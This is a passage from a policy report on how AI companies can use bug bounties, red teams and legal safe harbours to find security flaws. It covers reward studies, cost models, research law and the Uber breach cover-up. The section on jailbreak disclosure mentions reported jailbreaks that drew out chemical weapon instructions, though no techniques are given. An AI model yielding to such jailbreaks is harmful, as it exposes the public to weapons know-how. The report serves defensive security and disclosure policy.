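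The 2021 article has more data and a better way of separating cause from effect. The earlier model could give wrong results if, for example, companies tend to start bounties when existing programmes are doing well. But Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if customers believe that new programmes won't reduce the number of reports they receive. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that there is no effect.

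Sridhar and Ng also measured how strongly hunters respond to pay, using *elasticity*, the percentage change in the number of flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. They put it at between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, so doubling the reward would bring in only about 10 to 20 per cent more valid reports. A company's revenue and fame also had little effect on the number of reports. They concluded that firms with small budgets can still benefit from a bounty. However, they couldn't measure how severe the flaws were, so they would have missed any effect of higher rewards if hunters had reported much worse flaws but no more of them.

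*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) largely filled that gap using Google's records. It covers 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services, called Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged.

| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
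|---|---|---|---|
| All | No figure here | About 13 more | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate, though the two studies used different programmes and methods. The response for Tier 0 was far stronger, but the interval is wide because there were few flaws, which work out at six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after.

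The higher rewards hardly changed the number of new hunters, but a small group of the newcomers was unusually productive, and experienced hunters shifted their efforts towards the flaws that now paid more. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws incidentally and will report them for any reasonable sum, while a minority treat hunting as a job and pursue the highest rewards.

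There are some reasons for caution. A flaw's tier describes where it is, not how severe it is. When Google's reviewers rated severity directly, the elasticity for high and critical flaws was only 0.26. Google also changed the categories in its reward table when it raised the rewards, which may have affected how staff labelled flaws. In October 2024, it launched a separate programme for its cloud services. If cloud flaws are excluded, the overall increase disappears, but the increase in Tier 0 remains. Two Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed had no significant increase of any kind.

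If AI companies' bug hunters behave similarly, OpenAI's November 2026 bounty increase may not bring in many more valid reports, but that wouldn't make it a failure. A better test is whether OpenAI learns about more flaws like Parameter's.

### What is public about red teams

Nothing comparable exists for red teams, whose reports usually stay private.

The best pooled evidence comes from CBEST, a British scheme in which financial firms undergo realistic attacks on their live systems. Even its results used to go only to the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) covers the latest review, which came out in January 2026.

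That review, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, covers 13 assessments, in which regulators counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. A tactic is a step in an attack, such as sending a convincing email or moving to another machine with a stolen password, so the 469 isn't comparable to the Pentagon's 138 flaws. The regulators also pooled the results, so the total doesn't show whether every firm had similar problems or a few firms had most of them.

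The descriptions of what went wrong are more useful than the count. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Help desks did too little to verify callers, and some firms had not separated their software development systems from the systems that run the business. Poorly configured monitoring tools missed early signs of an attack or failed to detect data leaving the network. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious insider.

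Few of these weaknesses would earn a reward under OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty rules, which mainly cover software. The weaknesses closely resemble those CISA's team found in a federal organisation. This is good evidence that red teams find problems that bounties miss, though part of the difference arises because bounty rules stop hunters from looking for them.

CBEST's results also come from a selected group of firms that are large, heavily regulated and important to the financial system. An AI company with newer systems and less experience with regulators could do better or worse.

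### Breadth and depth

A simple model shows why a crowd and a team are good at different things. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that 200 hunters search a company's systems independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup> ≈ 98%

Now suppose that an intruder needs three such flaws to reach the model weights, and that nobody will see the danger unless one person finds all three. Each hunter's chance is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. For the whole crowd it is:

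1 − (1 − 0.02<sup>3</sup>)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.16%

A red team that spends weeks on the problem might have a 50 per cent chance at each step, which gives it a 12.5 per cent chance of completing the chain. In this example, the crowd is almost certain to find any given flaw, but the team is about 78 times as likely to find the whole chain.

The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, because a company can break a chain by fixing any one of its links. With 200 hunters, somebody will almost certainly find at least one of the three flaws. The trouble is that a link may look too minor to report. If only one in 20 of the hunters who notice a link reports it, each hunter has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting a given flaw. The chance that the company hears about any of the three is then:

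1 − 0.999<sup>600</sup> ≈ 45%

That is still well above the team's 12.5 per cent. But the company may not realise the significance of a minor report, and may leave it at the bottom of a long queue. A red team that completes the chain can show which link to fix first. So it makes sense for a company to pay for small flaws in the systems around its most valuable assets, even when a hunter can't show any harm.

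The model also assumes that the hunters are independent, which they aren't. They read the same tutorials, run the same scanners and start with the same obvious pages. In an extreme case, the 200 hunters might fall into ten groups of 20, with everyone in a group finding the same flaws. The crowd would then do no better than ten independent hunters, and its chance of finding a particular flaw would drop from 98 to 18 per cent.

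Hunters also differ greatly in skill. Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that the top 7 per cent of hunters sent nearly 40 per cent of valid reports, or about nine times as many per person as the rest. If two of the 200 were as skilled and persistent as the red team, they would have a 23 per cent chance between them of completing the chain. Hacktron's break-in shows that such outsiders exist, and Google's experience in 2024 suggests that high maximum rewards help to attract them.

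A company can also improve its red team's odds by running an assumed breach exercise, which skips the first step. In this example, that raises the chance of success from 12.5 to 25 per cent, but the company doesn't learn how hard the first step is.

### What AI tools change

Existing studies of bounties describe people who worked mostly without today's AI tools for finding flaws. Wang and colleagues note that their data end before such tools were released, and they expect the economics of bounty hunting to change dramatically.

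An older model of the market may be a better guide than the older data. HackerOne built it with researchers from MIT and Harvard to study how attackers and defenders compete for undiscovered flaws. eWEEK reports that bounties in the model mainly removed the easy flaws, while paying people to build tools that find whole classes of flaw had a bigger effect. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* says that bounties still help find flaws faster, especially in less mature software. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so it had little reason to exaggerate the case for tools. But these results come from a simulation and depend on what the modellers assumed.

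Companies now have such tools. In one Chrome update, Google credited three high-severity flaws to Big Sleep, its own AI agent, and paid no reward for them. *Google Pays $100,000 in Rewards for Two Chrome Vulnerabilities* lists them beside flaws from the same update for which Google paid outsiders, including $10,000 for one flaw. A single update isn't enough to tell whether Google's agent or the outsiders found flaws more cheaply, or whether the outsiders also used AI.

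AI could make individual bounty hunters better at finding flaws while making their searches more alike. Suppose a new model raises each hunter's chance of finding a particular flaw from 2 to 10 per cent, but all 200 hunters use it in the same way and get the same results. The group's chance of finding the flaw would then be 10 per cent, down from 98 per cent when they worked independently. In practice, hunters will give the model different instructions and point it at different targets, so the loss of variety will be less extreme.

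### Estimating what both searches missed

If a bounty and a red team search the same systems, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that a bounty finds 40 flaws, a red team finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The bounty found 10 of the red team's 25, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws there are, the total must be 100:

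estimated total = (first search × second search) ÷ overlap = (40 × 25) ÷ 10 = 100

Together the two searches found 55 different flaws (40 + 25 − 10), so an estimated 45 remain undiscovered. These numbers are also invented, but a company could do the same calculation with its own lists of flaws.

With lists this short, chance can change the estimate a lot. If there really were 100 flaws, an overlap of 7 or 13 would be unremarkable, but it would give an estimate of 143 or 77. The method also assumes that each search is as likely to find one flaw as another, and that finding a flaw in one search does not affect the chance of finding it in the other.

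If the two groups search in different places, these assumptions fail and the estimate is too high. Suppose a company has 100 flaws, half in its public products and half in its internal systems. The bounty covers only the products and finds 40 of the 50 flaws there. The red team finds 5 flaws in the products and 20 in the internal systems. About 4 of its 5 product flaws will also be on the bounty's list, so the formula gives 40 × 25 ÷ 4, or 250 flaws, instead of 100. The company can avoid this error by comparing the lists only for systems that both groups searched.

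The opposite error, underestimating the number of flaws, is more dangerous because it is reassuring. Suppose there are 200 flaws, 20 of them easy to find. The bounty and the red team both find all 20 easy ones. The bounty also finds 20 hard ones, and the red team finds 5 different hard ones. The formula gives 40 × 25 ÷ 20, or 50 flaws. The two searches have found 45, so the company would think that only 5 remained, when 155 do.

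Both errors are likely in practice. Atefi and colleagues found that rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report, which suggests a limited number of easy-to-find flaws, while other flaws can stay hidden for a long time. They also found that employees and outsiders report different types of flaws. Quick repairs also raise the estimate, because the second search can't find what the company fixed after the first. The errors may partly cancel out, but a company can't tell from the totals alone. The overlap estimate is most useful as a warning. If two thorough searches of one system find almost none of the same flaws, there are probably many more to find.

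### Why raw counts mislead

One simple way to compare bounties and red teams is by cost per flaw found, which can be calculated for bounties from public figures.

| Programme | Cost | Flaws | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average public programme, in an analysis cited by Sridhar and Ng | $85,000 a year | 156 | About $545 |
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | $150,000 in total | 138 | About $1,090 |
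| Chrome, over three years to 2013 | $580,000 | 501 | About $1,160 |
| Firefox, over three years to 2013 | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| Google Tier 0, extra flaws after July 2024 | About $53,000 more a month | 3 more a month | About $17,600 |

These rows don't measure the same costs. The Pentagon's figure includes the platform's fee and most of the cost of sorting reports. The average for public programmes leaves out platform subscriptions, management and the staff time spent on reports. The last row includes only the rewards, and its figure holds only if the higher rewards caused the whole increase in Tier 0 flaws.

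The last row is still the most relevant to an AI company, which cares more about its most sensitive systems than about the average website. Finding an extra flaw there cost about 16 times as much as finding one through Hack the Pentagon. That could easily be good value, since a flaw in a service that protects millions of accounts may do thousands of times as much harm as one on a public information page.

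For the same reason, the cost per *serious* finding is a better measure than the cost per flaw. Suppose a bounty costs $200,000 and finds 100 flaws, 5 of them serious, while a red team costs $300,000 and finds 8 flaws, 6 of them serious. The bounty costs $2,000 per flaw and the red team $37,500, so the bounty looks nearly 19 times cheaper. But per serious finding, the bounty costs $40,000 and the red team $50,000. These figures are invented, because no public source gives the figures for red teams. Even the cost per serious finding doesn't count what a red team shows about whether anyone noticed the attack.

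Severity ratings from bounties and red teams are hard to compare. Bounty programs often rate flaws individually, while red teams rate an attack route that may include several minor flaws. The company also has a reason to rate bounty reports low, while a red-team contractor looks more effective if its findings seem severe.

The published cases are not typical. Agencies and companies like to announce successful pilots, while a bounty that brought in only worthless reports may close without an announcement. The public hears about red teams mainly when a regulator publishes a summary or a client is proud of the result.

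The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. A company that spends $300,000 on a red team could have hired two more engineers instead, and counting findings does not show what those engineers would have found or prevented.

### A fair trial

A company could settle much of this by having a bounty and a red team search the same systems over the same period with the same budget. A third group, made up of the company's own engineers using its usual AI tools, should get the same budget. This experiment would begin to answer the question that Wang and colleagues left open.

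The groups would interfere with each other if they all tested a single live system. One might change a password that another was relying on, and repairing a flaw after the first report would prevent the other groups from finding it. The company should therefore make three identical copies of the systems, filled with invented data. When a group finds a serious flaw, engineers can fix the live version at once and leave the copies unchanged.

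The budget has to cover rewards, platform fees, wages and the hours that staff spend reading reports. A bounty's budget is harder to fix in advance than a red team's, because nobody knows how many valid reports will arrive. The company could set aside a fixed sum for rewards, close the bounty when the money runs out, and record how long that took.

The company should also plant some flaws, including a few that are dangerous only in combination. Since it knows how many it planted, it can measure what each group missed without relying on the overlap estimate. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so it should report the results for each separately.

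When the search ends, an editor rewrites every finding in the same format and removes any sign of who found it. At least two outside experts then rate each finding without seeing each other's ratings. They rate single flaws first and complete chains of flaws afterwards, so that a red team gets credit for a chain but can't count each minor step in it as serious. The company should choose its main measure before the trial starts. A sensible choice would be the number of distinct serious flaws found for the same money.

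Tests on copies of software can't measure how employees respond to a deceptive phone call or an intruder on the network. The company could test this in a second stage, in which only the red team would take part and try to reach a decoy file of model weights on the company's live systems. The company would measure the time to detection and how far the team got, and it should publish these results separately because the bounty would produce no comparable results.

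One company's trial would probably not be enough to show which method finds more serious flaws. If the bounty found 6 and the red team 9, the difference could easily be luck. Even if those were the true averages, about 13 companies would have to run the same trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, under standard statistical assumptions, and more if the results varied much between companies. Few companies could afford to run that many trials alone, and rivals would be reluctant to share the details. Each company could instead send only its blind ratings and costs to an independent body, which would publish the totals without saying whose systems had which flaws.

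## Legal protection for researchers acting in good faith

Searching someone else's computer for flaws can be a crime, and a researcher who reports a flaw gives the company evidence of the search. The hunter who was considering three weeks' work on ChatGPT could expect $280 on average from a $5,000 reward. If the search also carried a 1 per cent chance of a dispute costing $50,000 in lawyers' fees, the expected legal cost would be $500, and the hunter would lose money even if the three weeks cost nothing. (The legal figures are invented too.)

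Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas studied researchers' experiences of legal risk in 2026 and found that broad anti-hacking laws discourage good-faith work, according to *Running With Scissors*, the blog of disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection. A study of this kind can show that researchers fear legal risk, but not how many flaws go unreported because of it.

### What a researcher risks

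The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access one has. Victims can also sue under it, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum, so a company that hires consultants to find out what a harmless researcher did could easily reach it.

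In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the offence of exceeding one's access. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a database that he was allowed to use for work. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use that part of the database and his reason for looking did not matter. It did not decide whether a limit on access must be technical, such as a password, or can be a written rule.

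The law can be unclear for bounty hunters. Sandeep Hodkasia retrieved other users' Meta AI prompts by changing a number in a request. No technical barrier stopped him, but he had no reason to think the prompts were open to him. Meta paid him, so no court had to decide whether he had broken the law.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser can act on websites for its users. According to disclose.io's weekly bulletin, *Policy Pulse* (2026), the court reasoned that when a user directs an agent to a site, the user is the one accessing it. By the same reasoning, a researcher would probably be responsible if their agent went out of scope.

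Copyright law creates another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. An exemption for good-faith security research has to be renewed every three years, and the latest petitions were due on 24 August 2026, according to a later issue of *Policy Pulse*. The exemption matters more to someone taking apart a downloaded app than to someone testing a website. Trade-secret law is also a risk. *Running With Scissors* notes that in July 2026 a federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones because of trade-secret claims.

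Terms of service are a contract, and they often prohibit reverse engineering and automated data collection, which researchers need. Breaking them can lead to a lawsuit or a closed account. Losing the account can be worse for someone who studies a model that only one company offers. Researchers also have to obey the law where they live and possibly the law where the server is, so work that one country tolerates may still be prosecuted in another.

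### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make the kind of device or service they tested, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort money does not count as good faith.

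Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge. If the specialists advise against it, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes need the Deputy's approval. The policy also rules out charges for merely breaking a website's terms, for example by creating a fictional account. Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* describes this as bringing the department's guidance closer to *Van Buren*.

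The DOJ's CFAA charging policy leaves large gaps. Krebs on Security points out that defendants cannot rely on it in court. It has no effect on civil suits or state laws, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that some state laws are even broader than the CFAA and that a future administration could withdraw the policy at any time.

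The Justice Department's policy appears to still be in force. The department has archived the announcement with a warning that the information may be outdated, but archiving it does not repeal the policy. In August 2026, *Policy Pulse* still described American researchers as depending on the policy. Leonard Bailey, a Justice Department lawyer who helped bring it about, gave a conference talk on its origins that summer.

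Even companies that hack with the government's approval face a similar gap in legal protection. On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum allowing vetted private companies to attack foreign criminal groups online. According to *Policy Pulse*, the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that the memorandum purports to give these companies immunity from federal prosecution but does not seem to protect them from civil suits.

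### What a safe harbour clause contains

A company can do more than a prosecutor to protect people who test its systems, because the legality of testing depends largely on whether the company permits it. Its safe harbour clause may contain authorisation to test, a promise not to sue and conditions.

The most valuable part of a safe-harbour clause is the authorisation. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes access without authorisation, so a researcher who had permission has not committed the offence, and neither a prosecutor nor the company has much of a case. A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it, so if the clause contains nothing else, a prosecutor could still argue that the access was a crime.

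OpenAI explicitly permits researchers to test in compliance with its policy and promises them safe harbour. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, but does not explicitly authorise that research. It also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. Read strictly, this requirement is circular, because whether the research is legal may depend on whether Anthropic authorised it. A court would probably treat an open invitation to look for flaws as permission, but adding a sentence that explicitly authorises the research would settle the matter.

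Both companies withhold protection from anyone who uses threats. A further weakness of Anthropic's clause is that Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher made a good-faith effort, so in a serious dispute it would be judging its own case. It does say it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the rules, and it does not apply new rules to flaws that researchers have already disclosed.

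HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* recommends that a company and a researcher who disagree about whether research was done in good faith look to common industry practice, and that the company not withdraw protection afterwards without clear evidence of bad faith. HackerOne enables its standard security clause by default for new programmes. But the entry for that clause is blank in its record of Anthropic's May 2026 rules, so Anthropic probably relies on its own wording.

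| | OpenAI | Anthropic | HackerOne's standard clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | Explicit, within the rules | Implied by the invitation to test | Explicit, for good-faith research |
| Who decides on good faith | OpenAI publishes a definition | Anthropic alone | Both sides, with common practice as a guide |
| Research on a model's behaviour | Safe harbour within the rules, but no reward from the security bounty | Out of scope, with a separate email address | A separate clause that a company can adopt |

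The Justice Department's policy covers "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may not have found such a flaw. In January 2026 HackerOne therefore introduced a second standard clause for AI research, which covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or produce unintended outputs. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the clause builds on the 2022 policy. The clause does not widen a programme's scope, so a company could adopt it and still exclude a particular model from testing.

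A safe harbor clause binds only those who agreed to it. A customer whose data a researcher has seen, or the maker of software that the company uses, may still have a claim against the researcher. GitHub warns researchers of this. To limit the risk, it shares details of a report with an affected third party only after that party has promised not to take legal action, and it reveals the researcher's name only with written permission. Anthropic also keeps names confidential unless the law requires otherwise, but its rules let it share the details of a report with third parties without first getting such a promise. It could adopt GitHub's rule with little effort.

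### Protection by statute in Europe

A statute can protect researchers who test a system without its owner's permission, whereas a clause in a company's terms can cover only that company's own computers. European countries are at different stages of adopting such protections, and some of their rules would help a researcher much less than they first appear to.

Britain still relies on the Computer Misuse Act of 1990, which makes unauthorised access an offence and has no defence for research in the public interest. RUSI, a British defence think tank, traces the attempts at reform. The government announced a review in 2021, and ministers rejected amendments in 2022. Sir Patrick Vallance recommended adding such a defence in a 2023 review, but as a minister in January 2025 he opposed amendments because they might create a loophole. In December 2025 the security minister promised reform.

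In February 2026, opposition MPs were still asking for a review of whether researchers need a legal defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The government has since put a defence in its National Security Bill, but by June 2026 disclose.io was reporting that it would cover only about 300 of 69,600 researchers. Eligibility seems to depend on chartered status, a senior professional qualification. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

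Vallance's worry about a loophole is reasonable, since criminal hackers could also claim to be doing research. But limiting the defence to people with a certain title is crude, because it would exclude most of the bug hunters who report flaws to AI companies, however carefully they worked, and might protect a reckless chartered professional. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants the law changed, proposes judging what the person did. A defendant would have to show that the likely benefits outweighed the harm, that they took reasonable steps to limit the risk, and that they acted honestly and competently.

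Portugal's decree-law 125/2025 protects good-faith researchers even without the owner's explicit permission, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). They may act only to find flaws and must report them immediately. They must not install malware or overload a service, and they must delete any data within 10 days after the problem is resolved. A researcher in Lisbon who found a flaw at an American AI company would still need to consider American law.

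CyberUp also lists Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta and the United States as places that protect researchers. Including the United States is generous, because its protection from prosecution is a policy that the government can withdraw. Belgium's rules are firmer. Since 2023, researchers there have been able to test systems without permission if they act proportionately and without intent to harm, and notify the national cybersecurity centre.

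Latvia published a draft law in July 2026 and took comments until 28 August. The draft would let researchers test important organisations' systems, and those organisations could not use bounty terms to narrow that right. *Policy Pulse* points out that protection would depend partly on what happened to the system rather than on what the researcher intended. If a fragile server failed during a careful test, the researcher could lose protection. This is a realistic problem, because Hacktron repeatedly crashed the programs it tested while studying an image library.

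The Latvian draft also leaves the criminal law unchanged. An official note explains why compliant research should not count as a crime, but it does not bind prosecutors or courts. In June, Latvian police had opened criminal proceedings against cybersecurity expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analysed a breach at the company Latvijas Valsts meži. *Policy Pulse* suggests adding good intent to the legal test and treating damage as evidence that the researcher could rebut. That would be fairer, because a badly built server can be damaged even when a researcher works carefully.

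### Proposals for people who test models

Testing a model's behaviour usually means breaking the company's usage rules, because testers have to ask for things the rules forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage this work by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it.

Longpre and a larger group had proposed two voluntary commitments earlier that year in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. One was a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. The other, a "technical" safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A company cannot easily tell from a prompt whether a researcher or a terrorist is asking about nerve gas. The group therefore suggested that universities or another independent body could vet researchers beforehand, so that companies would not choose their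 own critics.

In 2025 many of the same people published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Cohen and Sherrets, two co-authors who work for HackerOne, summarise its proposals in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* as standard report forms, clear rules of engagement, legal protection and a central hub that passes reports on. The hub is needed because a flaw in one company's model is often present in others. HackerOne sells disclosure programmes, so it would benefit if companies took this advice.

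*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and the number of questions ranged from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form from MITRE, an American non-profit.

Longpre and colleagues also found that a researcher who saves a sexual image of a child as proof of a flaw may commit an offence, because possessing such images is a crime whatever the reason. They found guidance on this for only one of the 12 systems.

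Their own tool, also called FLARE-AI, asks a few sorting questions and then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The reporter can download the result or send it to several companies and coordinating bodies at once. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the tool cannot make a company reply or promise not to sue.

### What the companies say, and the complaint against them

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who had both tried to report jailbreaks, argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that the system for reporting them does not work. They report that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of dangerous requests. His evidence included partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. They also report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all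 exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and OpenAI gives a similar explanation for excluding them from its security bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Even if Google is right about most cases, its argument better justifies refusing to pay for each report than leaving people without a proper channel for reporting. Google's thumbs-down button sends no acknowledgement and has no place to describe a method.

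Another complaint concerns the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's private jailbreak bounties. Anthropic's terms bar participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Secrecy can make sense after a fix because a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model, but that is also a good reason to tell the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements do not clearly allow this disclosure.

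Anyone can report a universal jailbreak that produces information about biological threats through a form linked from Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, so the claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report one goes too far. But the form does not guarantee an answer, and it may be of little use to researchers who don't know about it.

Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that help with hacking than it is in its biological programme. Anyone can report one for its Fable 5 model without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to outside pressure, since the American government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. The difference may also be partly because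 software makers can patch a flaw that a model has helped someone find, while there is no equivalent fix for a published recipe for a virus.

Their main proposal is an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected company and let researchers publish after a limited delay. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for ordinary software since 1988, and FLARE-AI can already send it reports. In the meantime, they want companies to publish their grading criteria and let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. These changes would be easier than creating a new institution and would not require anyone to publish a dangerous prompt.

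### When the flaw is in a vendor's software

OpenAI could not have authorised Hacktron's attack on OpenAI's forum, because the forum ran on Discourse's servers. The Justice Department's policy would probably have protected the researchers from federal charges, because they reported quickly and left only a harmless proof. It would not have stopped Discourse from suing them.

A researcher's legal risk depends largely on where the test takes place. Hacktron ran many of its experiments on its own copy of Discourse, whose code is free to use, which carried little legal risk, but it took on more when it attacked a live server. Some commercial programs, including many business tools, run only on the maker's computers, so researchers can't test their own copy and need the maker's permission.

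When researchers test the connections between OpenAI's agents and outside tools, OpenAI requires them to follow the outside companies' terms, which may forbid the test. An AI company could ask its most important suppliers to consent to such testing when it signs or renews their contracts, then list those that agree in its bounty rules. Until a supplier agrees, researchers could report a suspected weakness to the AI company without testing it, and the company could raise it with the supplier. OpenAI already reports flaws it finds in suppliers' software under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*.

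### When the researcher keeps going

Companies pay more for evidence of serious damage, which the first proof of access often doesn't provide. Yet Anthropic forbids researchers to exploit a flaw beyond what is needed to prove it exists, and OpenAI's rule on other people's data has much the same effect.

OpenAI's permission covers only testing within its rules, so it probably did not cover Hacktron's takeover of an employee's account. The Justice Department has said it won't usually bring cases based only on limits in a contract or policy, as SC Magazine reported. But its policy singles out people who knowingly enter a part of a system that is closed to them, such as other users' emails, and taking over an employee's account seems much closer to that than to breaking a contract. The researchers' good faith would then have been their main protection.

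Cathedral's position is harder to judge. Anthropic's rules require researchers to report any data they reach inadvertently, and Anthropic accuses Cathedral of leaving things out. If that is true, Anthropic could decide on its own that Cathedral has lost its safe harbour. Under HackerOne's standard, both sides would have to compare Cathedral's conduct with common practice, which would be fairer.

A better rule would let researchers report the first proof of a flaw, describe the next step and ask for permission to take it. The company could promise to answer within 24 hours and to pay a bounty based on the flaw's likely damage, even if it refused permission. OpenAI fixed the flaw Hacktron found within a day, so this promise seems realistic for serious flaws. Researchers would have less reason to take risks, and the company would know which accounts they were about to touch.

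### When a bounty payment hides a breach

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber they had copied its data, and they demanded money. The data covered about 57 million riders and drivers and included some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through the company's bug bounty. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

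The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the commission ten days before he learned of the new one. Uber disclosed the theft only in November 2017, after a new chief executive took over. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact.

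Sullivan's crime was hiding the theft from investigators, partly by paying the hackers, so his case does not make it dangerous to pay honest researchers. The hackers would also have failed OpenAI's and Anthropic's current rules, which require people to report flaws without conditions. They could not have relied on the Justice Department's policy either, because it excludes extortion.

The harder case is a researcher who downloads too many customer records by mistake, reports this honestly and hopes for a reward. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws do not make clear whether good-faith research counts as a data breach, and that permission given in advance may help to distinguish the two. This uncertainty gives a company a motive to call an embarrassing intrusion "research". The company can guard against that by letting its lawyers decide whether it must notify anyone, rather than the security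 team whose defences failed. Letting researchers speak to the authorities despite a non-disclosure agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks, would also make it harder for a company to use a bounty to conceal a breach, as Uber did.

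## Security testing run or required by governments

A company has a financial reason to spend on security only up to the loss it would otherwise expect to suffer itself. But the theft of a powerful AI model would also harm other people, such as patients at a hospital that criminals used the model to attack.

Suppose, using invented figures, that spending an extra $50 million a year on security would cut the chance of a theft by 2 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the spending would save it $20 million a year on average and leave it $30 million worse off, so the company turns it down. If the theft would also cost everyone else $10 billion, the same spending would save $220 million a year in all, more than four times its price.

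A security measure is worth buying if:

reduction in the chance of theft × loss from a theft > cost of the measure

The company counts only its own loss, while a government should count everyone's. In this example, the company would buy the measure only if its own loss were at least $2.5 billion.

A government could close the gap of $30 million a year by fining companies that lose a model. The fine would have to be $1.5 billion, because the measure reduces the chance of paying it by 2 percentage points. If half of all thefts went unnoticed, the fine would have to be $3 billion. Many thefts might go unnoticed, because spies try not to leave traces. Testing a company's defences avoids this problem because it can reveal poor defences before a theft happens.

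### Whether the market is enough

Opponents of government involvement reply that the market already punishes breaches. Customers leave, insurers raise premiums, and a company about to sell shares, as Anthropic is, wants to look safe. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), adds that several leading companies have published security plans and have the money and skill to carry them out.

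These pressures increase the company's own loss, perhaps beyond the $2.5 billion at which it would act unprompted, but they mostly leave out other people's losses. An insurer pays the AI company's claims, not those of a hospital that never bought a policy from it. Customers can leave only if they hear about the theft, and they would have little reason to leave if the thief copied a model without touching their data.

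Mitch and colleagues point out that a company racing its rivals may see security as a cost that slows it down, and has even less reason to spend on it if it thinks the others aren't. A common standard would let each company spend more on security without falling behind.

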